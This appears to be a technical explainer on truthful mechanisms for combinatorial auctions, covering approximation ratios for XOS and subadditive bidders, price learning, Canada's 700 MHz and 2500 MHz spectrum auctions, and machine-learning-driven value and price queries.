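The auctioneer sets a price for each item and deals with the bidders one at a time. Each bidder buys their favourite bundle among the remaining items.

If nothing a bidder says can change the prices they face, they do best by buying the bundle they most prefer at those prices. Earlier bidders affect which items remain, but they have already left and cannot react to what the bidder does. Later bidders cannot affect what the bidder receives or pays, so truthfulness is a dominant strategy.

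Each bidder answers a single demand query. With forty items and a thousand bidders, the answers take 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, whereas exact maximisation takes at least 138 billion bits. The remaining question is how much welfare such a sale produces.

### Half the maximum welfare from half-price items

For XOS bidders, good item prices always exist. In a welfare-maximising allocation, each bidder i gets a bundle O_i, and one of bidder i's price lists gives O_i its value. The contribution q_j of an item j in O_i is its number on that list. The contributions of all the items add up to the maximum welfare W.

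If the auctioneer prices every item at half its contribution, the sale produces at least W/2, whatever the order of the bidders. The proof uses the fact that welfare is the seller's revenue plus the bidders' utilities:

1. The items that sell bring in half their contributions as revenue.
2. Any item of O_i that never sells was still available when bidder i arrived. The unsold items of O_i are worth at least their total on bidder i's list, and they cost half of that. Bidder i could have gained the other half by buying them, and chose something at least as good.
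3. Revenue therefore covers half the contributions of the sold items, and utilities cover half those of the unsold ones, which makes W/2 altogether.

Suppose items A, B and C are for sale. Bidder 1 has two price lists, (8, 4, 0) and (0, 6, 8). Bidder 2 wants only C and values it at 10, and bidder 3 wants only B and values it at 3. The best allocation gives A and B to bidder 1 and C to bidder 2, for a welfare of 22. A, B and C contribute 8, 4 and 10 to this welfare, so their prices are 4, 2 and 5.

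| Order of bidders | A | B | C | Revenue | Utilities | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 first | Unsold | Bidder 1 | Bidder 1 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2, then 1, then 3 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 before 1 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 3 | Bidder 2 | 11 | 10 | 21 |

If bidder 1 comes first, they prefer B and C (14 − 7 = 7) to A and B (12 − 6 = 6), and nobody else wants A. In the proof, the guaranteed 11 is the 7 in revenue from B and C plus the 4 that bidder 1 could have gained from A. The actual welfare is 14.

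These prices cannot guarantee more than half the optimal welfare. If a single item has a contribution of 10 and a price of 5, a bidder who values it at 5.01 may arrive and buy it before the one who values it at 10.

Assadi and Singla (2019), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, prove a version with weaker assumptions. The auctioneer can take the contributions from any good allocation, not just the best one. The prices may also be inaccurate. If some items are each priced between δ times and half their contribution, the sale produces at least δ times the total contribution of those items. The other items may have any price, because they neither add to the guarantee nor reduce it.

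The auctioneer still has to learn roughly what the items contribute. If the auctioneer asked the buyers, they could lower their own prices by lying.

### Asking bidders who will not buy

The usual solution is to set aside a random group of bidders, learn from them, and sell to the others. The final mechanism of Assadi and Singla works like this:

1. With probability 1/2, the auctioneer sells all the items as one bundle in a second-price auction and stops.
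2. Otherwise, each bidder joins the sample with probability 1/2. Sampled bidders win nothing. An honest protocol finds an allocation among them with at least half the welfare they could reach. Call its welfare E.
3. The auctioneer sells to the remaining bidders, using only prices that correspond to contributions between E/m² and 8E. Items that contribute less than E/m² add up to less than E/m, so ignoring them costs little.

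The first step covers the case in which one bidder dominates. If a single bidder accounts for 90% of the maximum welfare, the sale loses that welfare when the bidder is in the sample, and E is far too low when the bidder is not. If any bidder accounts for at least an eighth of the maximum, selling everything as one bundle yields at least an eighth, or a sixteenth after allowing for the coin toss. If no bidder accounts for that much, then with probability at least one half, the sample and the remaining bidders could each reach a quarter of the maximum welfare on their own.

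Sampled bidders gain nothing from either lying or answering carefully. Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, give them a reason to take care by having them compete for the whole set of items in a second-price auction that takes effect with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the highest bid sets the scale of prices for everyone else.

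### General valuations

Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira showed in 2006 that this approach gives a ratio of order √m for general valuations. To see why, suppose the auctioneer has a good estimate of W and charges W/(2m) for every item, and that no bidder values the whole set at more than W/√m. All the items together cost W/2, so if every bidder could buy their bundle from the best allocation, their utilities would total at least W/2.

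- If at least √m/4 items sell, the revenue is at least W/(8√m).
- If fewer items sell, each of them spoils at most one bidder's bundle, worth at most W/√m, so the total loss is below W/4. The other bidders could have bought their bundles, so the utilities add up to at least W/4.

If some bidder values the whole set at more than W/√m, selling it as one bundle produces at least that much welfare. Choosing between the two methods by coin toss therefore guarantees expected welfare of at least W/(16√m). The same argument works for fractional shares, so the estimate can come from the linear program described earlier.

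For general valuations, a randomised mechanism can be truthful and lose only a constant factor in the approximation ratio, because short protocols cannot do noticeably better than √m even when bidders are assumed to be honest. The best known deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio of order m/log m. With 65,536 items and constants ignored, the ratio is 256 for the randomised mechanism and 4,096 for the deterministic one.

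### Progress for submodular and XOS bidders

If bidders are honest, protocols with little communication can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal welfare for submodular and XOS bidders, so truthful mechanisms had a larger gap to close for these classes. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) lists the approximation ratios reached since 2005. All of them hold for XOS bidders and omit constant factors.

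| Year | Ratio | Value for 65,536 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 (deterministic) | √m | 256 |
| 2006 | (log m)² | 256 |
| 2007 | log m · log log m | 64 |
| 2012 | log m | 16 |
| 2016 | √(log m) | 4 |
| 2019 | (log log m)³ | 64 |
| 2020 | (log log m)² | 16 |
| October 2026 | log log m | 4 |

The last column shows that the later ratios are of little use for auctions of ordinary size. The number of items would need more than 180 million digits for the 2019 ratio to beat the 2016 one, and nearly 20,000 digits for the 2020 ratio to do so. Only the 2026 ratio equals the 2016 one at 65,536 items.

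A single price for all items is enough for a ratio of order log m. Suppose each item's contribution to the maximum welfare is one of the sixteen amounts 1, 2, 4, ..., 32,768. The auctioneer picks one of these amounts at random and charges half of it for every item. This is the right price for the items that contribute the chosen amount, and the sale produces at least half their total contribution. Each amount is chosen with probability 1/16, so the expected welfare is at least 1/32 of the maximum. In general, the number of amounts that matter grows like log m. Dobzinski (2016) notes in *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* that no auction with a single price for all items can guarantee more than a logarithmic ratio.

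He improved on this by using sales as evidence. In the example, he would divide the sixteen amounts into four chunks of four consecutive amounts. For each chunk, a random group of bidders arrives in random order and faces a uniform price of half the lowest amount in the chunk. This sale may already produce much of the chunk's total contribution. If it does not, it must have sold items that make up much of that total, though perhaps to the wrong people, because an unsold item would have been a bargain for the bidder who should have it. The items are then known, and a random guess among the four amounts gives an item the right price a quarter of the time. A different group of bidders then buys at the guessed prices.

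The auctioneer cannot tell which case applies, so it tosses a coin to choose between the guessed prices and a randomly chosen chunk sale. Either way, the loss is about a factor of four instead of sixteen. With log m amounts, the loss is a factor of √(log m).

### Narrowing each item's price in rounds

Assadi and Singla applied the idea repeatedly. In each round, a fresh random group of bidders faces a few possible prices for every item, and the results narrow each item's price range for the next round. After about log log m rounds, the remaining range is small. They prove that in every round, either the ranges narrow correctly for most items, weighted by contribution, or one of the sales already yields good welfare.

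To stop bidders from punishing one another's earlier answers, the auctioneer has them answer for all the sales of a round at once.

Assadi and colleagues simplified this to a binary search. The table shows the search for one item whose right price is 64, where the candidate prices are the powers of two from 1 to 32,768.

| Round | Remaining prices | Trial price | Does the item sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
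| 1 | 1 to 32,768 | 256 | No |
| 2 | 1 to 128 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 16 to 128 | 64 | Yes |
| 4 | 64 and 128 | 128 | No |

The final price is 64. The auctioneer runs this search for all the items at once. Each bidder is randomly assigned to one of five groups, four for the trial rounds and one for the final sale. The auctioneer also picks at random which of the five sales counts. Each bidder takes part in only one sale, at prices that depend only on other bidders' answers, so answering honestly is optimal.

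The search can go wrong, since an item may sell above its right price or fail to sell below it. The proof shows that neither mistake wastes the item entirely:

- If the item sells above its right price in some round, that sale brings in enough revenue if it counts.
- If the item fails to sell at or below its right price, the bidder who should have it could have bought it in that round.
- If the search ends at the right price, the item contributes to the final sale, by the same argument as in the half-price lemma.

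Each case of the proof requires the bidder to be in a particular group and a particular sale to count. With five groups, this has probability 1/25. In general there are about log log m groups, so the ratio is of order (log log m)².

A bidder's items may go through different cases in different rounds, so the bidder may be able to buy only some of them in each round. By subadditivity, the values of these parts add up to at least the value of the whole. The mechanism therefore also works for subadditive bidders, but the best item prices known for them lose another factor of log log m. This gives a ratio of (log log m)³, compared with log m · log log m before. In *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations*, MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026) still give it as the best truthful ratio for subadditive bidders as of October 2026.

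The constants are large. For 65,536 items, the method uses 64 candidate prices, six trial rounds and seven groups. The factors in the proof, including 7² = 49, multiply to at least 784, so the guaranteed share is at most 1/784. This is less than the share of about 1/512 guaranteed at this size by the deterministic mechanism that sells either one bundle or one item per bidder.

The guarantees also hold only on average. Dobzinski's proof shows that his mechanism reaches half its expected welfare with a probability of order 1/√(log m), which may be small. An ordinary algorithm could run many times and keep the best result, but doing this with a truthful mechanism usually gives bidders a reason to lie.

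### The best ratio in late 2026

The 2020 method loses a factor of log log m twice, once because the bidder has to be in the right group and once because the right sale has to count. Rubinstein and Singla lose it only once by using prices at which an item is equally likely to sell or not. If an item has contribution q and price p, the seller gets p when it sells, and when it doesn't, the bidder who should have it could have gained q − p. Each happens half the time, so the average is q/2, whatever p is.

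Their mechanism takes the bidders in random order:

1. The first half win nothing. Their highest value for the whole set fixes the scale of prices.
2. The auctioneer divides the rest into blocks, whose number is proportional to log log m. For each training block, the auctioneer draws a price for every item, records the prices, and works out from the bidders' answers at which other prices each item would have sold. This changes the odds for the next draw.
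3. The last block buys for real, at one of the recorded price lists chosen at random.

As before, the mechanism tosses a coin to decide whether to sell everything as one bundle instead. Only the last block can win items, which loses a factor of log log m. Choosing among the recorded lists loses only a constant factor, because the lists are good on average.

Training can be this short because the prices need not be exactly balanced. The auctioneer only has to prevent an item from selling too often at low prices, when a sale brings in little, and too rarely at high ones. The auctioneer must do this for each possible dividing line between low and high prices. There are about log m such lines, and the number of rounds needed grows with log log m.

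This ratio of order log log m, published on 14 October 2026, is the best known for submodular and XOS bidders without any knowledge of their valuations. Assadi and colleagues had predicted that price-learning methods would not improve on it. Nobody has ruled out a constant ratio. The communication bound that Qiu cites for universally truthful mechanisms covers only two XOS bidders. Demand queries matter, because with value queries alone even randomised truthful mechanisms cannot achieve a ratio better than a fixed power of m for submodular bidders.

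### When the seller knows the distribution

A seller who knows the distributions of the bidders' valuations can set prices without sampling bidders. Michal Feldman, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier proved that if the valuations are XOS and independent, pricing each item at half its expected contribution to the maximum welfare yields expected welfare of at least half the expected maximum.

The proof again adds revenue and utilities, but a bidder's bundle in the best allocation now depends on everyone's valuations. Each arriving bidder therefore imagines a fresh set of rivals drawn from the same distributions, and considers the bundle that he or she would get in the best allocation against them. Each item's expected contribution to these bundles is the same as in the actual best allocation, and the bundles are independent of what earlier bidders bought. So an item that sells with probability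 s brings in at least s/2 of its expected contribution as revenue and (1 − s)/2 as utility.

A seller who must deal with bidders in a fixed order cannot guarantee more than half the optimal expected welfare, even with a single item and honest bidders. Suppose the first bidder values the item at $1, and the second values it at $100 with probability 1% and at nothing otherwise. Selling to the first bidder yields welfare of $1, and waiting for the second also yields $1 on average. A seller who saw both values before choosing would get $1.99 on average.

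In practice, a seller may have only past examples, and average contributions are hard to estimate from these because rare events can dominate the average. An item worth $1 million once in 10,000 auctions contributes $100 on average, but there is a 99% chance that a hundred past auctions would include no such case. Prices at which items sell about half the time avoid this problem. Rubinstein and Singla learn such prices from a number of examples proportional to log log m, and get within any fixed margin of half the expected maximum. With a single example, they still guarantee a ratio of order log log m.

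Subadditive bidders are harder to handle here too. José Correa and Andrés Cristi proved in 2023 that an online rule can guarantee a sixth of the expected maximum, and MacRury and colleagues achieved this efficiently, up to an arbitrarily small loss. Their algorithm allocates items by random scores instead of prices. A bidder draws a tentative bundle and scores its items by imitating the scores that rivals would produce. When all bidders are present at once, the items the bidder wins and the items it loses are roughly equally good on average. Together they cover the bundle, so by subadditivity the bidder keeps at least half the bundle's value. Handling bidders as they arrive lowers this fraction to a sixth.

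The best known ratio for posted item prices is still of order log log m, and whether such prices can reach a constant is open. *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) uses a four-buyer example to show that no online rule can guarantee subadditive bidders the ratio of one half that XOS bidders get. *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations* (2026) establishes a constant ratio for subadditive bidders from one sample per bidder.

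## Auctions that ask for only part of each valuation

The exponential lower bounds apply to the hardest valuations, and real bidders' valuations may be easier to handle. An auctioneer who asks each bidder about a few hundred well-chosen bundles cannot guarantee a good allocation, but might usually find one.

### Distributions that are hard on average

Nisan and Segal examined this possibility by drawing the valuations from a known probability distribution and requiring a protocol to do well only on average. Some distributions make the problem trivial. If each bidder's valuation never varies, the auctioneer knows the best allocation in advance and nobody has to send any bits.

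Other distributions are nearly as hard as the worst case. For some joint distributions of the valuations, any protocol that achieves noticeably more than 1/n of the expected maximum, the share that selling one bundle guarantees, must send, on average, at least

c · exp(m/(2n²) − 5 ln n) bits

for some positive constant c. The proof reuses the auction in which every bidder holds a long list of splits of the items, and short randomised protocols cannot reliably tell whether the maximum welfare is n, because some split is on every list, or only 1. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is then a single mixture of the two cases on which every short protocol often gives the wrong answer.

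Nisan and Segal consider only the cases with a shared split. A protocol that averages more than 1/n of the maximum welfare on these cases must sometimes reach a welfare above 1, which is impossible without a shared split. Running the protocol would therefore help distinguish cases with a shared split from cases without one. Since distinguishing them takes a lot of communication, the protocol must also use a lot.

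The valuations in this construction are correlated, because a shared split has to be on every list. For two bidders with independent valuations, Nisan and Segal prove a weaker bound. Under some distributions, reaching 99.5% of the expected maximum takes a number of bits proportional to the square root of (m choose m/2). For forty items, this root is about 371,000, compared with the worst-case minimum of 138 billion bits. Nisan and Segal did not try to improve the 99.5% figure and thought a much stronger result was likely.

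They do not claim that these distributions are realistic and acknowledge that realistic ones may need less communication. Averaging alone does not remove the difficulty, but the result leaves open how much communication an auction among telephone companies needs.

### A spectrum auction with 98 licences

In 2014, Canada auctioned 98 licences in the 700 MHz band, seven frequency blocks in each of 14 areas, according to the Smith Institute, which verified the results. The licences could be complements. Industry Canada's *Licensing Framework for Mobile Broadband Services (MBS)* explains that equipment made for blocks B and C did not work with blocks C1 and C2, so a company bidding on single licences might end up with licences it could not use together. The ministry therefore let companies bid on packages.

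To reduce the number of packages, the auction treated similar blocks as interchangeable. A company could ask for none, one or two of blocks B and C without saying which. Limits on how much spectrum one company could win reduced the number further. *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions* (Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff, 2016) puts the number of packages available to a national bidder at 18^14, or 18 choices in each of 14 areas.

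| Packages | Number |
|---|---|
| All sets of the 98 licences | 2^98 ≈ 3.2 × 10^29 |
| After grouping similar blocks | 54^14 ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Available to a national bidder | 18^14 ≈ 3.7 × 10^17 |
| Bids allowed per bidder in the final round | 500 |

A national bidder who used all 500 bids would bid on about one in every 750 trillion available packages. The auction software treated every other package as worthless to that bidder. Accounts differ on how much the 500-bid cap mattered. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, report that several bidders reached it, but *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* (2017) concludes from the published bids that bidders generally did not.

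In Canada's 2500 MHz auction in 2015, the eleven bidders submitted 2,239 package bids, or about 200 each on average. Free software on an ordinary computer found the winners and prices in a couple of minutes. Computing the best allocation from the bids was easy, so the quality of the outcome depended on which packages the companies had chosen to bid on.

### Price rounds and a final round

Both auctions were combinatorial clock auctions, which collect bids in two stages:

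1. In the clock stage, the auctioneer announces prices and each bidder names one package. Wherever demand exceeds supply, the price rises for the next round. The 700 MHz auction needed 106 such rounds, according to Industry Canada's *700 MHz Spectrum Auction FAQs*.
2. In the supplementary round, bidders can raise their earlier bids and submit sealed bids on other packages.

The auctioneer then picks the combination of bids with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each bidder. The clock stage is a series of demand queries, and the supplementary round lets bidders choose their own value queries.

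To stop bidders from hiding their interests until the end, the rules tie supplementary bids to earlier choices. Suppose a bidder asks for B in the last clock round, when A costs 10 and B costs 6. This choice implies that A is worth at most 4 more than B to the bidder. If the bidder later bids 9 for B, the rules cap the bid for A at 13. Honest bidders lose nothing, but a bidder who values A at 20 and asked for B as a bluff, or because of a tight budget, can no longer bid A's full value.

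In laboratory auctions, Kroemer and colleagues found that inconsistent choices in the clock stage reduced welfare by about 5% of the achievable total. In Canada's 700 MHz auction, no fixed valuation could explain the clock bids of six of the ten bidders. *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* reports a consistency index on which Videotron, the least consistent bidder, scored 0.88, meaning that its choices wasted about 12% of its spending. The reason for a company's inconsistency cannot be determined from these figures, but it may have revised its estimates after seeing how much others wanted.

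### Bidding languages

The 700 MHz auction used a simple bidding language in which each bidder listed packages and could win at most one of them. With "OR" bids, a bidder can win several packages at once and pays for each. Separate OR bids on 14 areas cover all 16,383 combinations of those areas, valuing each combination at the sum of its bids. But a bidder cannot use OR bids to express that two licences are substitutes, so it may win and pay for both when it needs only one.

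The US Federal Communications Commission went further in the first combinatorial format it used to sell spectrum, which Jacob, Scheffel and colleagues describe in *Hierarchical Package Bidding*. The auctioneer arranges the licences in a hierarchy of packages, and bidders may submit OR bids only on those packages. The time needed to find the winners then grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Like the fixed chunks of a maximal-in-range mechanism, the hierarchy serves bidders badly if the packages they want don't fit it. Brero and colleagues add that a bidding language designed for one kind of valuation may favour bidders with such valuations, which is awkward for a government.

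Bidders consider few packages even when the bidding language is flexible. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which bidders concentrated on packages they had selected beforehand, which reduced welfare by 4% to 11%. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), which reconstructs valuations from Canada's 3800 MHz auction, relies on the same habit and includes only packages on which companies bid.

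### Letting a model choose the questions

Brero and colleagues proposed that the auctioneer should choose the packages. Their auction uses only value queries:

1. Each bidder reports values for a few dozen random bundles.
2. The auctioneer fits a statistical model to each bidder's reports, which predicts the bidder's value for every bundle.
3. The auctioneer computes the allocation with the highest predicted welfare and asks each bidder for the value of the bundle they would get. If a bidder has already answered that question, the auctioneer looks for the best allocation that gives them a new bundle.
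4. The auctioneer repeats steps 2 and 3, sometimes leaving one bidder out of the calculation, until the questions run out.
5. The final allocation and the VCG payments use only reported values, never predictions.

If a bidder reports a value of 1 for item A and 10 for A and B together, an additive model predicts a value of 9 for B. The version that performed best also has a term for every pair of items, so it can represent substitutes and complements.

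Brero and colleagues tested the auction in simulated spectrum auctions with bidders who always answer honestly. They compared it with a clock auction, with and without a supplementary round. In the supplementary round, bidders report their true values for the packages they requested earlier and for the 100 or 500 others that would be most profitable at the final prices. The table gives the average welfare each auction achieved as a share of the maximum.

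| Simulated auction | Value queries per bidder | Learned queries | Clock stage only | Clock stage and final bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 items, 7 bidders | 100 | 100% | 88.8% | 100% |
| 18 items, 6 bidders | 500 | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| 98 items, 10 bidders | 500 | 96.4% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

The learned queries clearly do better only in the largest market, which imitates the Canadian auction of 2014. In the small markets, 500 well-chosen final bids describe almost everything a bidder cares about. This assumes bidders can find their most profitable packages. If they cannot, the clock auction does much worse.

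### Mixing prices and values

Asking about random bundles is a poor way to begin, because a company may never have thought about most of them. Asking what bidders would buy at given prices lets them start from the bundles they want, but an auction that asks only such questions may never find the best allocation. Suppose ten identical units are for sale. Bidder 1 needs one unit and values it at 90. Bidder 2 values ten units at 94, nine at 80 and fewer than nine at zero. The best allocation gives one unit to bidder 1 and nine to bidder 2, for a welfare of 170.

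Bidder 2 asks for all ten units at any price up to 9.40 per unit, and for none at any higher price. Nine units are never its best purchase, so the auctioneer never learns their value and can reach a welfare of only 94, or 55% of the maximum. Asking bidder 2 one question, its value for nine units, solves the problem. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) proves that in infinitely many auctions, unlimited price questions cannot secure noticeably more than half the maximum welfare, even if bidders also report their true values for every bundle they requested.

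Their auction therefore uses 40 price questions and then up to 60 value questions, with a neural network for each bidder guiding most of the choices. A price answer gives only a lower limit on a bundle's value, so after the switch to value questions, one exact answer can make a worse allocation look better than the current one. Each bidder's first value question is therefore about the bundle they would have won after the price stage. Without this question, average welfare in the largest market fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch and took about 20 more questions to recover.

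With 100 questions per bidder, the results over 50 simulated auctions of each kind were as follows.

| Simulated auction | Prices, then values | Learned value queries only | Learned prices only | Ordinary clock prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 items, 7 bidders | 100% | not reported | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| 18 items, 6 bidders | 99.96% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| 98 items, 10 bidders | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 92.5% |

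In the largest market, the gain over clock prices is 2.7 percentage points. Soumalias and colleagues point out that 2% of the 5.27 billion Canadian dollars raised in the real Canadian auction is more than 100 million. However, the clock-price results in this table do not include a supplementary round, and the earlier simulations show how much a round of good final bids can add.

These results are consistent with the lower bounds because the software builds each valuation from a formula, based on features such as how many neighbouring licences a bidder holds. In the auction with seven bidders, the pairwise model of Brero and colleagues can represent every valuation exactly. The hard cases in the proofs have no such pattern, since the value of each half-size bundle is independent of the others. How well learned queries work in a real auction therefore depends on how regular companies' valuations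 are, and simulations built on formulas cannot show this.

The newest work aims to reduce the number of rounds, since every round takes companies time. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network on simulated auctions to choose prices. In their smallest example, two bidders compete for one item, and the auction ends when exactly one of them wants to buy.

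| Values of the two bidders | Probability | Prices that end the auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 25% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 and 3 | 35% | 3 to 4 |
| 6 and 5 | 40% | 5 to 6 |

An auctioneer who always picks the price most likely to end the auction tries 5, then 3, then 1, and needs 1.85 rounds on average. The network learned to start at about 3.5. If neither bidder wants to buy at that price, both values must be low, and if both want to buy, both values must be high. The auction therefore always ends by the second round, and the average is 1.65 rounds.

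Paul Tosta and colleagues also prove that the first strategy can need arbitrarily many times more rounds than the best one. In larger tests, their network chose prices 300 to 900 times faster than an earlier method based on updating probabilities, but the earlier method usually needed fewer rounds. All their bidders are single-minded and the auctioneer knows which bundle each one wants, so whether the method would work for large spectrum auctions is still unknown.

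### Payments based on partial bids

VCG payments calculated from partial bids do not make honest bidding optimal, even when the only restriction is a limit on the number of bids. Suppose each bidder may bid on one package. Bidder 1 needs either A or B and values them at 6 and 5, and bidder 2 wants only A, at 7. If bidder 1 bids its true value of 6 for A, it loses and B stays unsold. If it bids its true value of 5 for B, it wins B and pays nothing. Had bidder 2 wanted B instead, bidding on A would have been better. Bidder 1 therefore has to guess what its rival wants, which it would not need to do in a full VCG auction.

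Missing bids also change what others pay. In the earlier example, bidder 1 bid 10 for two items together and lost, while the winners paid 3 and 4. If bidder 1 had left the pair off its list, the same winners would have paid nothing.

In the 700 MHz auction, Bell bid 2.58 billion Canadian dollars for the package it won and paid 566 million. Its payment depended on which packages its rivals had listed. The auction raised VCG payments where needed to make the outcome stable with respect to the bids, but this added only about 10 million to the total.

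Clock auctions can also let bidders harm their rivals. Kroemer and colleagues explain that after the clock stage, a bidder can sometimes raise the bid on its last package enough to be certain of winning it. It can then bid on packages it cannot win, which costs it nothing but increases its competitors' payments. Some regulators have responded by not revealing how many licences remained unsold in the last clock round, which makes such bids risky. *Strategic Complexities in the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, which draws on experience of advising bidders, disputes the promise that a company can just bid its true values on a handful of packages.

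In an auction with learned queries, a bidder's utility under VCG payments is the difference between two sums:

- the bidder's true value for the bundle they win, plus the others' reported values for theirs
- the highest total that the others' reports would support without the bidder

In full VCG, a bidder cannot influence the second sum. When the auctioneer asks for only part of each valuation, a bidder's answers affect which questions the others are asked, and so which of their values the auctioneer knows. Brero and colleagues reduce this influence by generating some questions from models that leave the bidder out. They also let bidders volunteer values for bundles they choose, so that a bidder who sees a better allocation can point it out by reporting true values.

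Honest answers form an ex-post equilibrium under two assumptions. The second sum does not depend on a bidder's answers when the other bidders are honest, and the auction finds the exact optimum when everyone is honest. Soumalias and colleagues can check the second assumption in simulations. Their auction found the optimum in all 50 simulated auctions with seven bidders and in 49 of the 50 with six, but in the largest market it lost an average of 4.8% of the maximum welfare.

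Brero and colleagues measured how much one dishonest bidder could gain in that market. The bidder was honest about bundles it might win and overstated its values for the others, to mislead the auctioneer about which allocations to explore when that bidder was left out. They even told the bidder how far it could exaggerate without winning an unwanted bundle, which a real company would not know. The table gives the average utility of a national bidder over 50 runs, with standard errors.

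| Share of the safe exaggeration used | Utility |
|---|---|
| None (honest) | 1,859 ± 95 |
| 25% | 1,883 ± 96 |
| 50% | 1,862 ± 96 |
| 75% | 1,850 ± 90 |
| 99% | 1,838 ± 94 |

The largest gain is 1.3%, and none of the differences is statistically significant, nor are those for regional and local bidders. With standard errors of about 5%, the test could easily miss a gain of a few percent, which would be worth many millions in a spectrum auction. The test also covers only one kind of lie, told by one bidder at a time. Brero and colleagues say that a full equilibrium analysis of such a complex auction is beyond current methods.
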